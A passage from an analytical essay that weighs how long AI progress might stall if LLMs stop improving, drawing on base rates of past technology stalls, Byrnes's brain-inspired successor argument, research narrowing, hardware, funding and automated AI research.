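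For AI, we can similarly assume that big advances come at random, on average once every $m$ years. The chance of at least one within three years is then $1 - e^{-3/m}$. Alexander's list has two such advances since 1967, the transformer and one other at least as big. That makes $m$ about 30 years and the chance about 10%. If we count only the years since 2010, and treat the chatbot training of 2022 and the reasoning models of 2024 as equally big, $m$ is about five years and the chance is 43%. Alexander's 25% falls between the two, so it's a reasonable guess, but the range is wide.

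### From a wait to a stall

Alexander's calculation measures the wait from today, but a stall would begin only when LLMs stop improving. By Lindy's Law, a later stall would probably last longer. If LLMs stopped improving in 2030 and nothing had replaced the transformer, the transformer would be 13 years old, and the median wait for a replacement would be 13 more years.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* he also applies the rule to the trend itself. He dates the era of scaling from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and gets a 22% chance that it ends within two years ($2/9$). Nobody has to accept that number, but it's interesting to combine it with his other estimate. Suppose the trend has a median of seven more years, the next transformer-sized advance a median of nine, and the two are independent. The chance that the trend ends first is then

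$$\int_0^\infty \frac{7}{(7+t)^2}\cdot\frac{9}{9+t}\,dt \approx 0.54$$

and if it does, the median gap is about 14 years. Only about 18% of such gaps would last less than three years.

This is much more pessimistic than Alexander's conclusion that a new approach might come soon enough to prevent a significant delay. He could reply that the two events aren't independent, because researchers would look much harder for a successor once LLMs stopped improving. That seems right, but it means the case for a short stall depends mostly on how researchers would respond and only a little on Lindy's Law.

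### Would growth resume where it stopped?

Alexander also claims that a new approach would probably start "wherever LLMs stop working, going at the same rate". If so, a stall would delay progress only for as long as it lasted. The claim depends on several assumptions.

The successor would need to suit the machines companies already own. A method whose steps mostly had to run one after another would gain little from a data center full of GPUs.

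The successor would also start behind LLMs unless it could take over what they had learned or relearn it quickly. Suppose LLMs level off at 180 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, where the best model scored 167 in September 2026. If the successor first appears at GPT-4's level, about 126, and gains 14 points a year, it would need almost four years to catch up, and the best score would stay flat until then. At twice that rate, it would need about two years. Neural translation closed a similar gap in a year, and speech researchers avoided one by keeping most of the old program.

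A promising candidate would have to exist already. Alexander expects the leading companies to go through proposals they "already have lying around". But he also writes that they won't risk pursuing new approaches while scaling LLMs still gets results. The second point weakens the first, because an idea that nobody has developed is rarely competitive when someone needs it. Random trial games, the idea that ended the first plateau in Go, had been around for 13 years before anyone made it work well.

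The claim about the rate has the least support. A new method has its own relation between compute and performance, so the successor might improve faster or slower than LLMs did. Even the transformer and the networks it replaced follow different scaling curves in OpenAI's 2020 paper, though both are neural networks trained to predict text.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden successor

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI modelled on the brain, argues in *Foom and Doom 1: Brain in a Box in a Basement* (2025) that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He thinks another approach will, and that it will go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most.

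Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less one learning method repeated many times. The instructions for building the brain fit in a fairly small genome, and they changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with the same brain design later invented farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that a fairly simple and very powerful learning method exists and that nobody has found it yet.

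He thinks such a method would need about a thousandth of the compute that companies used to train LLMs in 2022. A single gaming graphics card might be enough. Once the method was doing anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take at most 30 more person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that assumes LLMs lead to superintelligence, the equivalent figure is millions of person-years.

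The difference comes from how the two systems learn. An LLM becomes useful quickly by imitating what people wrote, but Byrnes thinks human knowledge then limits it. A system that doesn't imitate has to work everything out, so it looks useless for a long time. By the time it can hold a conversation or do original work, it has overcome most of the obstacles that could have stopped it. Byrnes compares such a system to AlphaZero, which was hard to get to the level of a skilled player but easy to improve after that.

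Past cases give Byrnes some support. Neural networks went from a summer project to a clear lead in speech recognition in about two years, and took about as long to do the same in translation. But these were single tasks with plenty of data and established tests. No AI method has gone from irrelevant to better than people at nearly everything, so Byrnes relies on his theory of the brain for the general case.

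Commenters on his post disputed that theory. One noted that the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, which at one byte each would need thousands of times the memory of a gaming card. Byrnes doesn't think a program would have to copy every connection, but his estimate depends on his account of what the brain computes, and neuroscientists don't agree on one. Another commenter doubted that a much better approach would turn up within five or ten years if LLMs failed, since neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's method.

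A third reader replied that cheaper computing power is a reason to expect one sooner. As much calculation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost an estimated $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030, so many more people could afford to experiment at that scale. The reader thought this argument alone didn't justify putting the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%. For comparison, Lindy's Law gives a 38% chance of an advance the size of deep learning within ten years, and a 53% chance of one the size of the transformer.

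If Byrnes is right, there could be a long wait before a short climb to superintelligence. A comment quotes his forecast as "probably 5 to 25 years". He concedes that people rarely miss a very profitable idea for years, although it happened with wheels on suitcases. He also compares the search to the Riemann Hypothesis, which was still unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. That comparison is weaker if the proof reported in November 2026 holds up, because an LLM helped to find it, and Byrnes expects LLMs to be no more than ordinary research tools in the search for their successor.

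In his scenario, it would also be hard for outsiders to tell how much longer a stall would last. Benchmark scores could stay flat for a decade and then jump within months, and the flat years would look the same whether the successor was one year away or thirty years away.

### The stalls that nobody lists

All these estimates draw on stalls that people remember, which are mostly the ones that ended. Suppose technology has stalled 100 times, and 40 of those stalls never ended. Historians write about all 60 recoveries, because each led to something people still use, but about only four of the failures. In their books, four of 64 stalls, or about 6%, are permanent, when the true share is 40%.

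Lists of finished gaps also underestimate how long gaps last, because the longest gaps are the most likely to be unfinished. The fix is to include unfinished gaps and record their length so far as a minimum, as with single processors in the table.

The record is also biased in the other direction, because people notice long stalls and give them names such as "AI winter" but can miss short ones. The plateau in image recognition was over before anybody had spotted it, and there may have been many more gaps of a year or two than anyone has recorded.

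Selection bias also affects the other side of the argument. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks forecasters who wrongly expected a trend to flatten, including official forecasters who predicted year after year that solar power was about to level off. Alexander picked these cases because the forecasts failed, so, like Henderson's history of lithography, they can't show how often such forecasts are wrong.

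### What past recoveries are worth

Even a perfect record leaves some doubt about the next case. A standard way to put a number on it is Laplace's rule of succession. It assumes that every case has the same unknown chance of ending in a permanent halt, and that before seeing any evidence, all values of that chance are equally likely. After $n$ independent cases with $s$ permanent halts, the probability that the next one is permanent is

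$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

For a hypothetical record of ten recoveries and no halts, the estimated chance of a halt next time is 1/12, or about 8%. Another common starting assumption gives 4.5%.

The condition that the cases are independent matters more. In nearly all the recoveries in the table, researchers benefited from cheaper computing. If cheaper computing caused the recoveries, all nine count as one, and the rule gives 1/3.

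Progress has also stalled outside computing. The airspeed record has stood for fifty years, since 1976. Before that, it had risen from about 41 kilometres an hour in 1906 to about 3,500, an average of over 6% a year. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how several kinds of engine took over from one another during that rise, from propellers to turbojets to ramjets. Until 1976, this history would have been an excellent example of the argument from precedent. Passenger flight has since become slower. Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound, retired in 2003, and no airliner since has matched it.

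In 1967 a rocket plane flew about twice as fast as the record, so physics wasn't the obstacle. Alexander attributes the stall to a lack of money and political will to develop the next kind of engine. A stall of this kind can last indefinitely even when engineers know how to end it.

The next table applies Laplace's rule to different sets of cases. It counts the stalls in processor speed and airspeed as permanent, although either could still end.

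| Cases | Number | Permanent halts | Chance that the next is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent recoveries (hypothetical) | 10 | 0 | 8% |
| All 13 rows of the table of gaps | 13 | 1 | 13% |
| The same, with the five neural-network recoveries of 2010–2016 as one | 9 | 1 | 18% |
| The same, plus the airspeed record | 10 | 2 | 25% |

Adding one case from outside computing raises the estimate from 18% to 25%. Adding solar panels or DNA sequencing, which kept improving, could lower it again. There is no neutral list of technologies to draw from, so these figures are more useful as evidence of how little ten cases can prove than as forecasts.

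A permanent halt is also a very strict definition of failure. A twenty-year stall would matter nearly as much to a government or a pension fund. Four of the ten gaps lasted about that long or longer, so Laplace's rule gives a 42% chance that the next one will too. That is probably too high for AI now, because three of the four began before 1990, when the field was tiny and a calculation cost many thousands of times more. But lowering the figure for that reason means relying on what has changed since then rather than on the record of past stalls.

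## What is different now that could shorten or lengthen a stall?

Most of the long stalls on record began in small fields with little money, whereas AI in 2026 is large and well funded. It has far more researchers than before, though more of them work on the same things. Investors have already put billions of dollars into rivals of LLMs while LLMs are still improving. AI systems now do part of the research. Progress also depends on very high spending, which could fall.

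### More researchers, fewer topics

*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a big success uses up the ideas its successor will need. New approaches often combine older ideas, as AlphaGo combined neural networks with tree search. If nearly everyone moves to the winning approach, few people are left to develop the other ideas a new one would need.

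Lu and colleagues tested this on 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. From each abstract, a program picked the ten words that best set it apart from other abstracts of the same year. They measured how unequally attention was spread over these keywords using the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every keyword appears equally often and close to 1 if one keyword gets nearly all the attention. The coefficient stayed near 0.26 until 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, and then rose to 0.33 within eight years.

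Suppose the most popular tenth of keywords and the rest each divide their attention equally among themselves. The coefficient is then the popular group's share of attention minus its share of the keywords. A rise from 0.26 to 0.33 would mean that the popular tenth went from 36% of the attention to 43%.

Lu and colleagues also followed researchers who changed fields. They assigned each person in each year to AI, systems or theory, depending on what that person mostly published. Of about 919,000 changes of field over 36 years, 54% ended in AI. Up to half would have ended there even if as many people had left AI as entered it. The figures imply that at least 70,000 more moves went into AI than out of it, which is a real shift but a much smaller one than the 54% might suggest. The AI category is also very broad. It includes recommender systems, fuzzy logic and even QR codes, and someone who builds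 a rival to LLMs counts as working in AI too.

The claim about exhaustion is based on a count of nouns in titles and abstracts, with every noun treated as an idea. A noun counts as established if at least ten papers use it in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years without that status. The share of new nouns jumped after AlexNet and after the transformer, and declined after each jump. The number of living nouns eventually fell below the S-curve fitted to it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. Structural biology showed a similar pattern after its own breakthroughs.

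This is the weakest part of the paper. "Attention" and "transformer" were common words long before 2017, so the paper may never have counted two of the most important recent ideas in AI as new, though it could have counted the name of a short-lived dataset. The fitted curve has six adjustable numbers per cycle, and the cycle from AlexNet to the transformer has only about six yearly data points, so a close fit proves little. Lu and colleagues themselves consider the data after 2022 too limited for a firm conclusion about LLMs.

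Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, measured variety differently. They drew random pairs of papers from the same year and compared the technical terms in their full texts. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of term $i$ in the two papers, the distance between them is

$$d = \sqrt{\frac12\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{2p_i}{p_i+q_i} + \frac12\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{2q_i}{p_i+q_i}}$$

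The distance is 0 for papers that use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 for papers with no terms in common. If two papers each use 100 terms equally often and share ten of them, the distance is $\sqrt{0.9}$, about 0.95.

The average distance between computer-science papers fell at an almost constant rate from 2015, when the data start, to 2025, while the averages for mathematics and physics hardly changed. The total fall was about 0.016, which in the example would mean sharing 13 terms instead of 10.

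So computer science was already narrowing two years before the transformer, which makes deep learning in general a more likely cause than LLMs. The narrowing also slowed slightly after 2022, when, by Lu's account, the biggest breakthrough should have narrowed the field fastest. The two samples differ, since Bekkerman and colleagues used only preprints, but in both the field is less varied than it was ten years ago.

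The number of researchers working on other topics can grow even as their share of the field shrinks. François Chollet loosely estimates that AI had a thousand times more people in 2024 than in 2015 or 2016. If that is even roughly right, 1% of the researchers of 2024 would outnumber the entire field of 2015 by ten to one. Lu and colleagues would answer that researchers who all follow one approach explore far fewer directions than their number suggests. They also found that the confidence computer-science conference reviewers state in their own judgement fell from 3.9 to 2.9 out of 5 between 2017 and 2025. Unsure reviewers may well prefer familiar ideas to strange ones.

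### Did OpenAI delay AGI?

Chollet argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He said OpenAI had led other companies to stop publishing their best research, and that excitement over LLMs had drawn people and money away from other work. He thought progress was faster in 2015, even with far fewer researchers, because they explored more directions.

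Secrecy could lengthen a stall. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI built its models on it. A company that found an equally important idea today might keep it to itself, leaving other companies stalled for longer. But secrets can leak, or others can work them out. DeepSeek, for instance, published a way to train reasoning models about four months after OpenAI had shown its first one.

The point about lost alternatives is harder to test, because nobody knows what researchers would have found with the money that went to LLMs. Chollet didn't explain his estimate of five to ten years. In the same interview, he said that existing technology had reached a plateau and that solving his ARC puzzles would need new ideas. Six months later, OpenAI's o3 solved most of them. He could reasonably call reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning a new idea, but OpenAI was the company he blamed,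 and it built o3 on the kind of model he had called an "off-ramp".

His estimate also leaves out the resources the boom paid for. A successor to LLMs could use the chips, the data centres and many of the engineers, and there would be far fewer of all three without ChatGPT.

### The hardware lottery

Whether a successor could use those chips depends on how well its calculations suit them. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

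Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by 1989 but had to wait for GPUs, whose arrival she calls a fluke. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Chipmakers now design for neural networks, so the hardware lottery favours them. Hooker's example of a more recent loser is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to fix some weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as their trouble with rotated objects. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors, but its performance collapses on GPUs and chips made for neural networks. When she wrote, a new chip took two or three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and it paid off only if its intended use lasted more than three years. That gives chipmakers a strong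 reason to design for methods already in use. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that the next loser could be text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage and then refines it instead of writing one token at a time.

Researchers have some influence over the hardware, though. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises them to develop methods for new kinds of chip before the chips are widely available, which also gives chipmakers a reason to build them. Something like this happened with GPUs, although it was luck that the games market had already created demand for them. Andrew Ng recalls in *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO* that Nvidia's chief executive supported his early experiments with neural networks on GPUs and chose to turn the company towards deep learning long before most people thought it a good idea.

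Hooker also grants that it is hard to tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware. Capsule networks might have disappointed on any machine. The hardware lottery is probably a small obstacle for a successor that is still a neural network, such as LeCun's JEPA or most modern reinforcement learning. It would be a large obstacle for a more unusual approach, and nobody can rule out that AGI needs one.

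### Rivals with money

In the 1960s, Frank Rosenblatt's main sponsor typically had no more than $50,000 for a project. Yann LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Adjusted for inflation, that is about 2,000 times as much. World Labs, founded by Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, has raised $1 billion.

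Both companies work on world models. AMI employed about a dozen researchers in March 2026 and planned to have 50 within six months, according to IO+'s *Europe’s $1B AI bet* (2026). Its funding comes to about $20 million for each of those 50. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, has warned investors not to expect a product in three months, because the work starts with fundamental research.

The results so far are modest. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* notes that AMI had neither a product nor a research result of its own when investors valued it at $3.5 billion. It did have earlier work to build on. In December 2025, LeCun and several future colleagues released VL-JEPA, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that understands images about as well as conventional models with two billion parameters. LeMagIT doesn't consider that a feat in itself, but VL-JEPA reportedly needs only about a third as many decoding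 operations. Transformer reports that an earlier Meta model, V-JEPA 2, let a robot move objects it had not seen before. More recent preprints from LeCun's circle support JEPA's aim but show that the current models are still brittle, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

World Labs is further along commercially and has released a system called Atlas to developers. But LeMagIT describes World Labs' first product as a tool for creative workers and architects, not a replacement for LLMs. The total raised for "world models" therefore overstates the money going into a successor to LLMs. LeBrun predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to attract funding.

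Pure reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton's preference, uses no human examples. An agent that learns only by trial and error needs very many trials, but a world model could reduce that number by letting the agent test actions in simulation first. Transformer's survey finds that this works so far only for fairly short and specific tasks. Hybrids of neural networks and symbolic programs have the least need for separate companies, because the makers of LLMs already add symbolic tools to their own models.

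Weak early results are only weak evidence against any of these. The University of Edinburgh's neural translator was the worst of its three systems in 2015 and the best in 2016. But IBM's superconducting switches worked very well in the laboratory, and the company never got a useful computer out of them. The funding makes it more likely that somebody will have developed a candidate by the time LLMs stop improving, but it doesn't make that candidate more likely to be the right one. In 1990 case-based reasoning was the obvious successor to expert systems, and it soon faded.

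The alternatives also attract people who know LLMs well. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who felt in his eighth year of studying LLMs that he was reaching a dead end. The large companies are exploring alternatives too. Google DeepMind announced plans at the start of 2025 for very large models that simulate the world, whereas the successor in speech recognition began as a summer project.

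### If investment fell

Training compute for the leading language models doubles about every five months, but better chips account for only one in four of those doublings. The rest depend on higher spending. The table shows what would happen to the largest training run if spending changed and chips kept improving at the same rate.

| Spending on the largest run | Its compute after five years (today = 1) |
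|---|---|
| keeps growing as now | about 4,000 |
| stays level | 8 |
| halves at once, then stays level | 4 |
| falls by 90% at once, then stays level | 0.8 |

After a 90% cut, five years of chip improvements would not quite allow a training run as large as today's largest. Even the last row may be optimistic, because a crash would also leave chipmakers with less money to develop new chips.

A fall in spending is quite possible. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports the AI100 panel's finding that investment in chips and data centres has surpassed that of earlier booms. Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of the gains in the US stock market in 2025. Yet the panel found no effect of AI in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, and concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way". New technologies often take years to show up in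 such figures, but investors may not wait that long.

The panel also says that data centres are straining supplies of electricity and fresh water. In November 2026, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Such local opposition could slow construction even if investors kept funding it.

If LLMs stopped improving, investors would have good reason to leave, and the field could lose funding just when it needed to search for a new approach. After expert systems disappointed, sponsors withdrew and attendance at AI conferences fell for more than a decade. Companies working on alternatives would probably suffer too, because they depend on some of the same investors. Nvidia, for example, has a stake in AMI. But AMI already has a billion dollars, which would last about ten years if it employed 50 researchers at a hypothetical cost of $2 million each per year, including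 compute.

A crash would also make computing cheaper for whoever was left. When the telecoms boom ended in 2001, many companies that had laid fibre-optic cable went bankrupt, but the cable stayed in the ground and later carried much of the internet's traffic. Owners of idle AI chips would have to rent them out for whatever they could get. A small group with an unusual idea might then be able to afford experiments that are too expensive for it today.

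Chips lose their value much faster than cables, though. At the present rate of improvement, a new chip in five years will do the same work for an eighth of the price and with about a fifth of the electricity. The chips companies are buying now would therefore help a great deal in a three-year stall but be almost worthless in a twenty-year one. Buildings and power connections would last longer.

Whether engineers would stay in the field is harder to predict. When Bernard Widrow moved from neural networks to antennas in the 1960s, progress on hidden units had to wait until someone else took up the work. Many of today's engineers would presumably find other work too, and those who left would fall behind. Still, far more people know how to train a neural network now than in 1970 or 1990, and their methods are in textbooks and free software. Anyone can also keep running the models that companies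 have released, at a small fraction of what they cost to train. A crash could stall growth in compute for a long time, but it would not return the field to where it was in 1990.

### Can AI systems find the successor?

Researchers in earlier stalls could never hand part of their work to the technology that had stalled. METR tentatively attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI. OpenAI seems to be counting on the same effect. The introduction to Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, quotes a post relaying a remark by OpenAI's Noam Brown that the company prioritizes AI that can do AI research over models that sell.

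Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes the optimistic case that future systems might handle the whole process of AI research, from choosing questions to designing experiments and testing new models. Better AI would then produce still better AI, and large gains could come from software alone, without better chips.

Naam doubts that this would run away. He calculates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would need to be about five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In the simplest model of such a loop, every unit of improvement leads to a further improvement of $r$ units, which leads to $r^2$ more, and so on:

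$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r} \qquad (r < 1)$$

The loop sustains itself only if $r$ reaches 1. If $r$ must grow five to ten times larger to get there, it is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and the feedback adds only about 11% to 25% to each original improvement. Naam stresses that the data are poor and that he could be wrong, since forecasters have often underestimated AI.

Naam's result is compatible with METR's. METR estimated how much AI speeds up research at one company, while Naam asks whether each gain leads to another just as large. AI could make researchers much faster without this happening, because later improvements may be harder to find. Bloom and colleagues found this pattern in computer chips, where each doubling took more researchers than the last.

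In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time needed to produce each new generation of AI shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the first generation takes a year and every later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into two years. If every generation takes at least a month because of training and testing, at most 12 fit into a year. Growth could still be extremely fast, and even faster than exponential if the generations brought larger and larger gains.

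But these arguments are mostly about speed, and a field at a dead end needs a different direction. Systems trained by reinforcement learning are best at tasks whose results a program can check quickly, such as making a training run cheaper or raising a benchmark score. New approaches usually do badly on such measures at first. An automated researcher told to improve translation scores in 2015 would probably have kept tuning the phrase-based system.

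On the other hand, researchers rarely had to invent the successor during a stall. Backpropagation, random trial games in Go and convolutional networks had all existed for at least ten years before they caught on. Someone had to take each unfashionable idea seriously and do a lot of tedious work on it. AI systems may be well suited to this, since they have no careers to protect and can work on many neglected ideas at once. This could partly offset the narrowing that Lu and colleagues describe, if someone asks the systems to look beyond the current approach.

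Testing those ideas would still take compute. A thousand experiments at a thousandth the size of the largest training run use as much compute as that run. Small experiments can also mislead, because some methods show their advantage only at scale. Convolutional networks needed about a million labelled pictures to beat their rivals clearly, so anyone who tested them on a few thousand would have rejected them. AI researchers would therefore be least useful after a crash in spending, when they could suggest far more experiments than anyone would pay for.

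The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis reported in November 2026 would be the best evidence so far that an LLM can contribute ideas that people had missed for more than 160 years. But a computer can check a proof step by step, and we have no comparable way to check whether a new learning method will eventually outperform LLMs.

If LLMs stopped improving, they would keep their existing skills, so researchers would have assistants at least as capable as today's. How much these assistants could help would depend on why LLMs had stalled. If they stalled because they can't learn from experience, as Sutton believes, the same weakness would limit their help in the search for a new approach to AI, which might take years of learning from failed experiments. Forethought acknowledges that current systems struggle with long and poorly defined tasks, and this search would be among the longest and most poorly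 defined.
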